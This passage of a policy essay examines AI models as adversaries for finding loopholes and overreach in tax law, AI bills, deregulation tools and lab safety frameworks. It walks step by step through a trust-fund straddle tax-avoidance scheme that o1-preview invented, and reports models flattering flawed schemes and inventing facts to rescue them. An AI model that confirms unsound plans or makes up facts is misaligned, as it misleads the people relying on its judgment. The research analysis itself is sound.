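Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked whether each scheme was "viable", even if not necessarily correct, and whether it was "correct", meaning that it would achieve its goals under the law supplied. Viability corresponds to having a "reasonable basis" in US tax law, which can protect a taxpayer who discloses a scheme from penalties if it later fails. Many schemes are viable but would lose in court, and the people who use them hope that nobody will audit them.

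| Model | Working schemes called viable | Sabotaged schemes called viable | Sabotaged schemes called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

The three zeros in the last column don't measure skill, because the researchers edited the sabotaged schemes until o3, Gemini and Claude called none of them correct. In the first drafts, the models kept assuming extra facts that would let the schemes succeed, so the researchers rewrote the sabotaged steps to rule those facts out. They did not track the "viable" answers during this process, so that column is more informative. It may still overstate the models' skill, because the rewriting made the failures plainer than they would be in an unedited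 scheme.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues use the term "agreement bias" for the models' tendency to confirm that a scheme works. Gemini also made the opposite mistake, rejecting eight of the 193 steps in the expert's legal analysis, in part because it didn't know that an American company pays no tax on dividends from a wholly owned American subsidiary.

The models were also poor at grading schemes that other models had invented. The researchers compared the models' grades with a tax expert's, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two graders put the schemes in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude. Claude never gave the lowest grade, and it graded half of the schemes higher than the expert did.

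An older model, o1, had reached a correlation of 0.89 on a simpler task, comparing one proposed step with the step in the real scheme. SocioHack's judge model likewise had a list of known patches to compare strategies with. A tester with a new AI law has no such list, so the lower correlations are a better guide to how a judge model would perform.

### A new tax scheme

Two models released in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, invented the schemes. Each answered one request of the kind described earlier for each of the 36 known schemes. The expert gave a top grade to any scheme that worked under the supplied sources, met the goals and made commercial sense, even if it was nothing like the original. Eleven of o1-preview's schemes and seven of Claude's earned top grades. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think these modest scores show that the models had memorized little,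 since a model could have earned a top grade by reciting the known scheme.

One of o1-preview's 11 working schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which is a pool of investments that a bank manages for several trusts, and a straddle, which is a pair of opposite bets. When one bet gains value, the other loses the same amount. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

1. The taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and other investors own 10%. The fund enters a straddle, and after a while one bet is up $100 and the other is down $100.
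2. The fund closes the losing bet. The taxpayer's share of the loss is $90.
3. The other investors put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share of the fund to 10%.
4. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer's share of the gain is only $10.

The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer can report a net loss of $80. The other investors report a net gain of $80, so the scheme saves money only if they pay tax at a lower rate or not at all. Congress had restricted using straddles to create losses, but o1-preview's scheme avoids the restriction by closing both bets in the same tax year.

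The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier example. The model might have seen a tax adviser's private papers in its training data, but the researchers think this is unlikely because advisers guard such plans closely.

*ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) calls the scheme "probably a loser in court", despite its top grade. The paper adds that users would probably have to report the scheme to the IRS, so it poses little danger to tax revenue.

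### What a filter leaves for the experts

Suppose a model proposes 100 schemes and 31 of them work, which is about o1-preview's success rate. Before an expert reads them, o3 discards the ones it classifies as not viable. If o3 performs as it did in the test, it keeps 35 of every 36 working schemes, or about 30 of the 31, and 12 of every 36 bad schemes, or 23 of the 69. The expert therefore gets about 53 schemes, and 57% of them work.

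The general formula for precision after filtering is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of all proposed schemes that work, *t* is the share of working schemes that the filter keeps, and *f* is the share of bad schemes that it keeps. For Claude Sonnet 4, *f* is 20/36 and precision falls to 44%. For Llama it is 34%, barely better than the 31% that an expert would get with no filter.

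Precision also depends heavily on *p*, the share of schemes that work. This share would probably be lower for a tester searching a whole AI bill without the hints the tax study gave its models. If only five in 100 schemes worked, o3 would pass about 37 of every 100, and 13% of those would be real.

A tester could accept a scheme only if both o3 and Gemini approve it. If 31 out of 100 schemes work, about 28 of those and nine bad ones would pass, for a precision of 76%. This assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently, but they probably share some.

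Asking o3 whether a scheme is "correct" gave perfect precision only because the researchers had rewritten the sabotaged schemes to produce it. o3 called 26 of the 36 working schemes correct and none of the sabotaged ones. Those rates make the question look like a much better filter, one that would pass about 22 real schemes and nothing else.

All of these models are at least a year and a half old. A newer study, *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a simpler kind of defect, contradictory facts in tax cases. In one case, a married couple filed both jointly and separately in the same year. When asked to calculate the tax, the four most accurate models declined to answer at most 15% of these cases. They usually ignored the contradiction and gave the answer to the original case. When asked to check the facts,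 the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported one in at most 5.5% of the sound cases.

The check worked only because it tested for a specific defect. The models could also report that a necessary fact was missing, and they did so for 80% of the sound cases. A judge model might therefore do better when asked narrow questions, such as whether a scheme contradicts its own background facts, than when asked whether the scheme works. The improvement may be smaller for tax schemes, because most flawed ones don't contain two sentences that contradict each other.

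### Would a court close the gap?

Judges can close some gaps through purposive interpretation, which means reading a law in light of its aims. In the earlier invented example of a compute rule, a company and its subsidiary each did part of a model's training, so neither crossed the threshold. A judge who read the rule literally would find that neither "developer" had to report its safety tests. A judge who read it purposively could treat the two as one developer, because the legislature wanted to see test results for every model trained with more compute than the threshold. Company safety frameworks generally lack this protection, since courts don't normally interpret them.

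Countries such as Canada and Australia have general anti-avoidance rules in their tax law. Broadly, these let the authorities cancel an arrangement's tax benefit if obtaining that benefit was its main purpose, even when the arrangement satisfies every specific provision. Under the principle of substance over form, judges base the tax on what really happened, whatever the documents call it.

American courts also use the related doctrine of economic substance, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. When the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have had a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Two decisions from 2026 show how hard it is to predict whether courts will let taxpayers use a gap in the law. Both involve the 2017 tax law's deduction for dividends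 that American companies receive from foreign subsidiaries.

In the first case, the taxpayer lost. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company, planned to sell its majority stake in Telenet, a Belgian company, to its own British parent, and expected a gain of $2.4 billion. The tax code would treat that gain as a deductible dividend, but only up to the amount of Telenet's accumulated profits. In December 2018, Liberty used transactions between related companies to create $4.8 billion of such profits on paper. Those profits would normally have been taxable too, but the tax applied only if Telenet still had an American owner on the last day of the tax year. Liberty completed the whole plan, including the sale, in four days, before that date.

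In the Tenth Circuit case *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), Liberty admitted that the steps that created the profits behind its tax deduction did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose except to save tax. It argued that this didn't matter because it had complied with the tax code. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed and disregarded those steps, which left no profits to support the deduction.

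Judge Allison Eid dissented in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States*. The statute applies the economic substance doctrine only where it is "relevant", and she thought the courts had to decide whether it was relevant before asking whether a transaction had any substance. In August the full court declined to rehear the case, over the objections of three judges. In the 2026 order denying the rehearing, Eid noted that the US Tax Court had adopted a similar view of the doctrine in 2025.

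In the second case, the gap survived. The 2017 law taxed companies once on their old foreign profits, measured no later than the end of that year, and introduced a new annual tax on foreign profits that started only with a subsidiary's next full tax year. The tax year of a Dutch subsidiary of the German company Siemens Healthineers ended in September, so neither tax covered its profits from January to September 2018. During those months, the subsidiary sold two companies to other members of the Siemens group, which increased its profits by about €819 million. It paid a dividend in March 2019, and its American owner deducted its whole $671 million share of the dividend.

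The Treasury had tried to close this gap with a regulation that would have disallowed $315 million of the deduction. In *Siemens Medical Solutions USA, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), the U.S. Tax Court unanimously refused to apply the regulation because the statute plainly allowed the full deduction, and a regulation can't override a statute. The Senate's version of the bill would have avoided the mismatch in dates, but Congress had chosen the House's version, and the court assumed the choice was deliberate. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the Treasury also argued in another case, *Keysight*, that it was merely closing an unintended loophole.

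An AI adversary could have found the gap in the Siemens case before Congress voted by comparing the provisions' effective dates. It would have had much more trouble predicting the two outcomes. Liberty lost because of what it did and why, and a draft law doesn't show how a particular company will use a gap. The legal arguments also differed. In the Siemens case, the government relied on its regulation and the judges did not consider whether the sales had economic substance, so Siemens's victory doesn't show that every use of the gap would survive in court.

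A judge model may also mispredict how courts behave. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 American federal judges. The task was to decide which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. Only one state capped the victim's damages. GPT-5 followed the formal law in all 200 trials, but the judges did so only 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unfair to a badly injured victim. *Judge AI* (Posner 2026) describes an earlier experiment, based on a war crimes case, in which language models decided more like law students than like professional judges.

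If models read loophole cases the same way, they may treat a gap as open when a judge would find a way to close it. But the experiments didn't involve loopholes, and Posner and Saran point out that some of the judges' departures may have been a legitimate use of discretion. The formal law also includes anti-avoidance doctrines. A tester could give the judge model those doctrines along with the draft and ask it to argue the government's side before it decides.

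### Are courts too slow for AI?

Even if courts can close most loopholes, they may do so too late. Broad doctrines such as economic substance work best when strange schemes are rare, because judges have to consider each one separately and after the fact. AI could make it easy for many companies to devise their own schemes. Courts would have to hear plausible arguments for each one, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. AI systems may also improve so quickly that a ruling no longer matters by the time it is made.

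The two tax cases support the point about delay. Liberty carried out its plan in December 2018 and lost its appeal in April 2026, more than seven years later. The Tax Court's ruling on Siemens's dividend also came more than seven years after the dividend. The cases are not evidence about the number of schemes, because human advisers designed Liberty's plan and nothing suggests that either company used AI.

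The threat of a court case did not deter Liberty either. It went through 16 versions of its plan while watching for new regulations. Its executives went ahead even though they knew that the Treasury could issue a new one after the sale and apply it retroactively.

The Treasury issued a regulation in June 2019, about 18 months after the law passed. Liberty had already completed its plan by then, as TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) points out. In 2022 a district court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had skipped the usual public consultation. This was the same regulation that the Tax Court refused to apply to Siemens. A regulator can therefore respond much faster than a court, but a court may invalidate its fix.

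The delay in Liberty's case did the government little harm because the company had already paid the tax and was suing to get almost $110 million back. Tax authorities can also collect unpaid tax years later. But a ruling in 2033 that a developer should have tested a model in 2026 could not undo any damage the model had done by then.

The effect of a delay depends on which side has to wait, and drafters can influence that. An AI law could require a developer that disputes its duties to report its safety tests in the meantime, just as Liberty paid first and sued later. Anthropic's draft bill would put more of the risk on the public, since the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. The drawback of requiring developers to comply first is that some will have to carry out duties they were right to dispute.

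Drafters have good reason to close a gap before the law takes effect, rather than leave it to the courts, when a violation could cause irreversible harm. A gap that only lets companies avoid a fee is less urgent, because the government can recover the money later.

### What people have to check, and what it costs

An expert in the field still has to check for facts and legal rules the model made up, since models invented facts to rescue the sabotaged schemes. A lawyer then has to judge how a court would react. Someone with commercial experience has to estimate whether the scheme would be worth its costs, and the drafters have to say whether they meant to allow it. Their intent can be hard to determine. In the Siemens case, the Treasury thought the gap was a mistake, while the Tax Court treated it as a choice by Congress.

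The tax study's nine hours per scheme are only a rough guide to the cost, because they cover writing up and verifying a known scheme, not checking a new one. If each check took nine hours and an expert charged $1,000 an hour, checking all 100 schemes in the earlier example would cost $900,000, or about $29,000 for each real one. If o3 filtered the schemes first, the expert would check 53 of them for about $480,000, or $16,000 for each real one.

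Experts can probably reject many bad schemes much faster than they can confirm real ones. If a bad scheme takes one hour and a real one takes nine, checking all 100 takes 348 hours, and checking only the 53 that o3 passes takes 294. Using o3 as a filter then saves only about 15% of the experts' time and loses roughly one real scheme. Before using a filter, a tester should measure how long experts take to dismiss a bad report.

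Even $900,000 is small for a tax authority compared with the $110 million that Liberty alone was trying to recover. With an AI law, finding the experts may be harder than paying them, because they need to understand both the law and how developers train models. The EU's AI Office is already short of technical staff.

Drafters can reduce the work by considering how much harm a patch would do if the report is false. When a clearer definition would close a gap without burdening anyone, they don't need to predict what a court would decide. For example, Congress could have aligned the dates in the 2017 law with a few words before the vote. If a patch would restrict a lot of ordinary conduct, the report warrants the full nine hours of work.

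## Can the same method find rules that reach too far?

A patch that restricts ordinary conduct can do more harm than the loophole it closes, so a tester also needs to search for overreach. A language model can help, but it needs different instructions, and there is much less evidence on how well it works. SocioHack, Shelter Check and the legal zero-day puzzles tested models on loopholes and broken provisions, but did not measure how often a model finds overreach or falsely reports it. An equivalent controlled study of overreach may not exist yet.

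A search for loopholes starts with someone who wants to escape a rule, and the tester can measure success by what that person gains. People caught by a rule that reaches too far are usually doing something ordinary, so the AI adversary has to imagine many kinds of harmless people and check whether the text applies to each. It can also play an official who stretches the rule to cover things its drafters never considered.

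Answer keys are scarce because overreach is seldom recorded. Tax schemes end up on official lists and regulators patch famous loopholes, but when a student drops a project because of a badly worded rule, usually nobody writes it down. Provisions that exceed their maker's legal power, like the German clauses that go beyond their cited legal basis, are an exception, since courts rule on some of them. Researchers could build a test from regulations that courts have upheld or struck down, though the models' training data may include those decisions.

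### The ambitious prosecutor

Chilson's *Red Teaming AI Legislation* uses SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to show how to play the role of an official enforcing a law. It draws on public choice theory, a branch of political economy that assumes officials respond to incentives like everyone else. Winning a case against a famous defendant helps a prosecutor's career, so Chilson reads the bill as a prosecutor looking for such a case would.

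In the scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of computers in California from starting. The damage comes to $400 million, and one woman's kidneys are badly injured when her home dialysis machine fails. A small subcontractor had checked the update with a tool based on a large developer's AI model. The prosecutor goes after the developer, which has the most money and the best-known name.

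SB 1047 set a threshold of $500 million in damage for a "critical harm", but it also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity". The prosecutor would argue that $400 million is comparable. A defense lawyer could answer that this clause was meant for other kinds of harm, because the $500 million threshold would be pointless if smaller losses also counted. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and would offer the accident itself as the main evidence.

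Chilson says the bill's supporters thought the word "reasonable" gave developers enough protection, because officials would only prosecute those who had behaved unreasonably. They had a point, since courts have long experience with reasonable care and an accident doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Chilson accepts that under the final wording a developer could avoid responsibility for some accidents.

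But the word restrains a prosecutor only if the case might reach a judge, and companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial even when they think they would win. Chilson saw this at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a similarly broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices and settles the great majority of those cases, usually with an order that binds the company for 20 years. This is a good reason to expect some weak cases to succeed, but it doesn't establish Chilson's stronger prediction that prosecutors would pursue developers after any serious incident, whatever the facts.

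The second official in the exercise wants to stop AI development and doesn't wait for an accident. An early draft of SB 1047 required developers to certify before training that a model would be safe. The official could have claimed that training must wait until the agency accepted the certificate. The final draft only required developers to "transmit" a copy of their safety protocol, which makes that claim much harder to defend. But the official could still open an investigation as soon as the protocol arrived and ask a court to halt development until the investigation ended.

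A tester could give a model either role, along with the bill and an invented incident, and ask it to write the strongest case it can. A second model could then write the defense. The first model will nearly always produce a case, so a case alone is weak evidence that the bill reaches too far. The useful result is the phrase the case depends on, such as "comparable severity", because drafters can narrow it. They would then have to check whether the narrower wording still covers serious harms they forgot to list.

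### Security researchers under ten state bills

disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) takes the harmless person's side. disclose.io campaigns for legal protection for people who look for security flaws in good faith. It read ten bills on frontier AI from seven states and asked how they would affect a researcher who has permission to test a system and uses an AI model to help. Four of the ten had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

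disclose.io found no direct overreach. The bills regulate large AI developers, and none creates a new offense for researchers or makes them liable for anything. But none contains a safe harbor, a clause protecting authorized security research that uses a frontier model. Michigan's HB 4668 tells developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't distinguish an attacker from a tester working under contract.

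The Michigan bill is concerned only with events that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No authorized test comes anywhere near that. disclose.io expects the harm to reach researchers indirectly:

1. The law requires a developer to write a safety framework that treats cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk.
2. The developer has to reduce that risk, so it restricts what its models will do with requests about hacking.
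3. It can't easily tell a tester's request from an attacker's, so it refuses both.

In draft guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, acknowledges the difficulty in the third step. But developers were already refusing such requests, and disclose.io says it is inferring that the laws will make developers stricter.

disclose.io gives a recent example of existing filters blocking security work. In July, an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the company had to use an open model on its own computers. disclose.io writes that this happened before most of the state measures existed. However, California's law had been in force since January, so the episode can't show how strict the filters would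 have been without any such law. Better evidence would come from sending the same authorized requests to models before and after a law takes effect and counting the refusals.

Small differences in wording among the ten bills can also determine whether they cover authorized security testing. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", which excludes a tester who has permission. disclose.io wants other states to copy this definition. Most of the enacted laws instead cover attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". That wording excludes a tester who directs the model, but it might still cover an automated scanner on an authorized job.

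disclose.io also proposes a sentence stating that nothing in the law requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems that the user is authorized to test. This would reassure developers' lawyers, but it needs its own search for loopholes. An attacker could claim to have permission, and a developer could cite the sentence to excuse weak checks on who its users are.

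An AI adversary could probably find the missing reference to authorization by comparing Michigan's definition with Connecticut's. It would be less likely to predict the refusals from the text, because those depend on how developers choose to comply. To catch indirect effects, a tester should ask the model to play the cautious developer as well as the researcher.

### The DOGE deregulation tool

The largest known official attempt to use AI to find excessive rules covered federal regulations in general, rather than AI rules. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump created and Elon Musk led, built a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations. DOGE estimated in a presentation that about 100,000 of them could be eliminated, according to a Washington Post report that Lambert quotes at length in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent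 of Federal Regulations*. DOGE planned to finish by January 20, 2026.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was an early user. Its version was called SweetREX, after the developer Christopher Sweet, and ran mainly on Google's Gemini models, according to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*. Freedom of information requests made public the instructions to staff, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). The tool checked each section of a regulation against the text of the statutes behind it and recommended deleting sections it found the statutes didn't require.

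Whether a statute requires a regulation is a poor test for overreach, because a statute can allow a regulation without requiring it. Congress often lets an agency decide which rules a program needs, and rules written under that power are lawful. The German search used a narrower test, which was whether the government had the power it cited.

HUD's nine criteria were broader still. Several concerned overreach, such as whether a section exceeded the statute or raised constitutional problems. Others required policy judgments, including whether a rule's costs outweighed its benefits and whether it held back innovation. Another covered sections that merely repeated the statute.

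The review process also favored deletion. The instructions called the proposed eliminations "the default case". Employees had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool proposed deleting, but only one to delete a section that it would have kept. The guide gave reviewers no estimate of how often the tool was wrong.

It isn't clear how many rules the tool flagged. The presentation reported "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, but those could include decisions to keep a section. It also credited the tool with writing "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, without saying how many there were. The 100,000 figure was a forecast.

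Evidence about errors is equally limited. One HUD employee told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had flagged a regulation as going outside the statute because it misread the regulation. These are false alarms about overreach in the strict legal sense, which a lawyer can check. Nobody can calculate the tool's precision from them without knowing how many of its reports were correct.

A tool that looks for rules to cut will find some, whether or not they are bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 sections out of 1,000 exceed an agency's power. A model flags 45 of them, but it also flags 455 of the 950 lawful ones. It has then recommended cutting half of the sections, as DOGE forecast, and 91% of its flags are wrong. Reviewers who have to justify each disagreement in writing would probably let many of the errors through.

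A simple check is to run the model twice on the same sections, once asking it for reasons to delete each one and once asking for reasons to keep it. If its verdict on a section changes with the instructions, a person should decide without relying on either answer. The check would not remove a political lean that appears under both sets of instructions.

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, from May 2026, quotes a person familiar with the documents who could not tell whether HUD had rescinded any rule based on the tool's output. HUD did not answer questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and its public inventory of AI systems did not include it. DOGE was due to close on July 4. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports that Russ Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress there would be no closing report.

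The government has cut far fewer rules than DOGE forecast. *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 646 deregulatory actions, of which 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, where permanent federal rules are collected. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, reports that the plan for 2026 targets 702 rules. These figures aren't directly comparable with DOGE's 100,000, because one action can delete many sections, and they include cuts that agencies prepared without the tool. But nothing in them suggests that agencies removed half of all federal regulations.

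The federal government has continued to pursue the idea since DOGE's early enthusiasm for it. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

### Scoring loopholes and overreach together

A drafter can test for both kinds of flaw by writing two lists of cases before the search starts, one of conduct the rule should cover and one of harmless conduct it should not. For the earlier invented rule on reporting safety tests, the first list might include a company splitting a model's training with its subsidiary, and the second a university making a small change to a published model. Lawyers or a judge model then apply each version of the rule to every case.

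The numbers in this example are invented. The drafters have 40 target cases and 60 harmless ones, and they write two patches in response to an AI adversary's reports.

| Version of the rule | Target cases caught (of 40) | Harmless cases caught (of 60) | Cases handled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 30 | 3 | 87 |
| Both patches | 38 | 15 | 83 |
| Ownership patch only | 35 | 4 | 91 |
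| No rule at all | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The two patches reduce the number of missed target cases from ten to two, but they raise the number of harmless cases caught from three to 15, so the patched rule handles fewer cases correctly than the original draft. A tester who scored only loopholes would still call the patches a success. Scoring only overreach would lead a tester to prefer having no rule, because that would catch no harmless cases, even though it would also miss every target case.

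Counting correct cases treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they rarely are. Together, the two patches catch 8 more target cases and 12 more harmless ones, so they are worth adopting only if missing a target case does more than 12 / 8 = 1.5 times as much harm as catching a harmless one. They easily meet that condition if the rule only requires a short report and a missed case could be a dangerous model that nobody tested. They might not meet it if the rule delays every release by six months.

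The drafters can often do better by scoring each patch separately. The first patch treats companies under common ownership as one developer. It catches five more target cases and only one more harmless one. The second patch counts all earlier training of a model, no matter who did it. It catches three more target cases but also 11 more harmless ones, including the university. The drafters could keep the first patch and rewrite the second.

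The scores mean little unless the lists are realistic. One entry on the harmless list, such as authorized security testing, may represent thousands of people, while another represents almost nobody, so the drafters should weight entries by how common and how serious they are. They also have to agree on which list each case belongs to, and it would be better to argue about that before the vote than in court. Chilson and the supporters of SB 1047, for example, might disagree about the developer in the 2030 scenario.

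The drafters should also apply the rule to the harmless cases under more than one reading. A fair-minded lawyer might find that it covers three of them, while a lawyer reading it as an ambitious prosecutor would might find nine. The six extra cases show where the wording depends on an official's restraint. This test would still miss the effect that worries disclose.io, because none of the ten bills covers the security researcher under any sensible reading. To find that effect, the drafters would also have to ask what a cautious AI company would stop the person in each harmless case from doing.

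## How do lab safety frameworks and technical standards fare as targets?

AI companies rely partly on their own frontier safety frameworks to decide when to hold back a model. These frameworks are unusual targets for an AI adversary because the company with the most reason to exploit a framework is the one that wrote it. The company can interpret the framework generously or rewrite it, whereas a taxpayer has to find a way around the tax law. The adversary should therefore play the company's managers a year or two after the framework was written, when a model is ready and a competitor is about to release a better one.

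### Who interprets and changes a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps most decisions inside the company. Under version 3.4, in force since July, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately, and they propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a group of internal safety leaders review the safeguards on dangerous models but leaves the final decision to the company's leadership.

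A company can also excuse its own breaches. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four areas where it fell short of the letter of its first policy. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In the next version, Anthropic clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months. It said the short deadline had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but a company couldn't extend a legal deadline after missing it.

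The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies keep their promises were limited and that no standardized external audits existed.

### When a law refers to the framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives safety frameworks some legal weight. It requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish one, according to Fortune (2026). The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a framework.

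The rules on revising a framework are looser. Neither California's rules nor the EU's stop a company from weakening its promises. Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision* that a company in California must publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models must send the AI Office each update within five business days.

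Judges may still end up interpreting some frameworks, and an early dispute shows what they might have to decide. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that this meant "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework also required protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing the model without those protections.

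OpenAI replied that a model needs those protections only if it is also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it can work alone for long periods, but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical newsletter article, adds that OpenAI has no robust way to assess such autonomy. If so, OpenAI's reading makes the protections depend on a condition it cannot reliably check. An AI adversary might have found the ambiguity before OpenAI adopted the text, by asking what the company must do about a model that is good at hacking but not very autonomous.

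Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that weakened its framework to avoid fines would be practicing avoision, since it would obey the law, defeat the law's aim and save money. There is little evidence yet that SB 53 has had this effect. Zhu compared three framework revisions from before the law took effect with five from afterward, and found that the share of significant changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few to rule the effect out.

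Companies have also started writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its duties under California's law and the EU code, and Anthropic has a similar Frontier Compliance Framework. Anyone running an AI adversary against these documents needs to know which one a regulator would enforce, because a promise that appears only in the other may have no legal force.

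### How strong the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of these documents. It scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the process. Each score runs from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention a practice, to 100%. A promise that the company "may consider" something scores lower than a firm one.

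Four human researchers did the scoring. One made the initial judgments on three of the subjects, another made those on governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% |

A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. The most common weakness was in looking for unknown kinds of risk, where no company scored above 10%. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The companies also had few concrete plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Seven of the 12 companies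 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The scores have limits. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten. The study measures whether a framework contains a promise, not whether the promise is any good. A company could score well with a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities, even if that threshold was so high that no model would reach it in time. An AI adversary would be more useful for finding that kind of problem, because it would look for dangerous models that the threshold misses.

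### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's older promise was much simpler to state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, its commitments to delay a model have depended on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations:

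- Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

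An AI adversary would look for situations that neither commitment covers. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are about to build highly capable models, and two of the competitors have strong safeguards but the third doesn't. Anthropic has no lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither commitment requires it to delay. They also don't require a delay when Anthropic lacks good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgment.

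This gap is mostly a policy choice, because Anthropic explains why it wants the exception. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy also makes the exception harder to use quietly, because the board and the Trust must approve the company's risk report if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises that a company won't keep, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

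OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception when OpenAI introduced it.

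The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as other companies behave worse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, one more model with weak safeguards may add little risk. If "more protective" means more protective than the competitor, the least careful company sets the minimum for every company with such a clause. An AI adversary could suggest a patch, such as a short list of safeguards that OpenAI would keep whatever its competitors did. OpenAI would then have to decide whether it wants that limit.

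### Defining a doubling of AI progress

Anthropic has repeatedly had to rewrite its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily produce twice the progress. Version 3.1 specified that Anthropic meant progress, and version 3.4 changed the threshold again.

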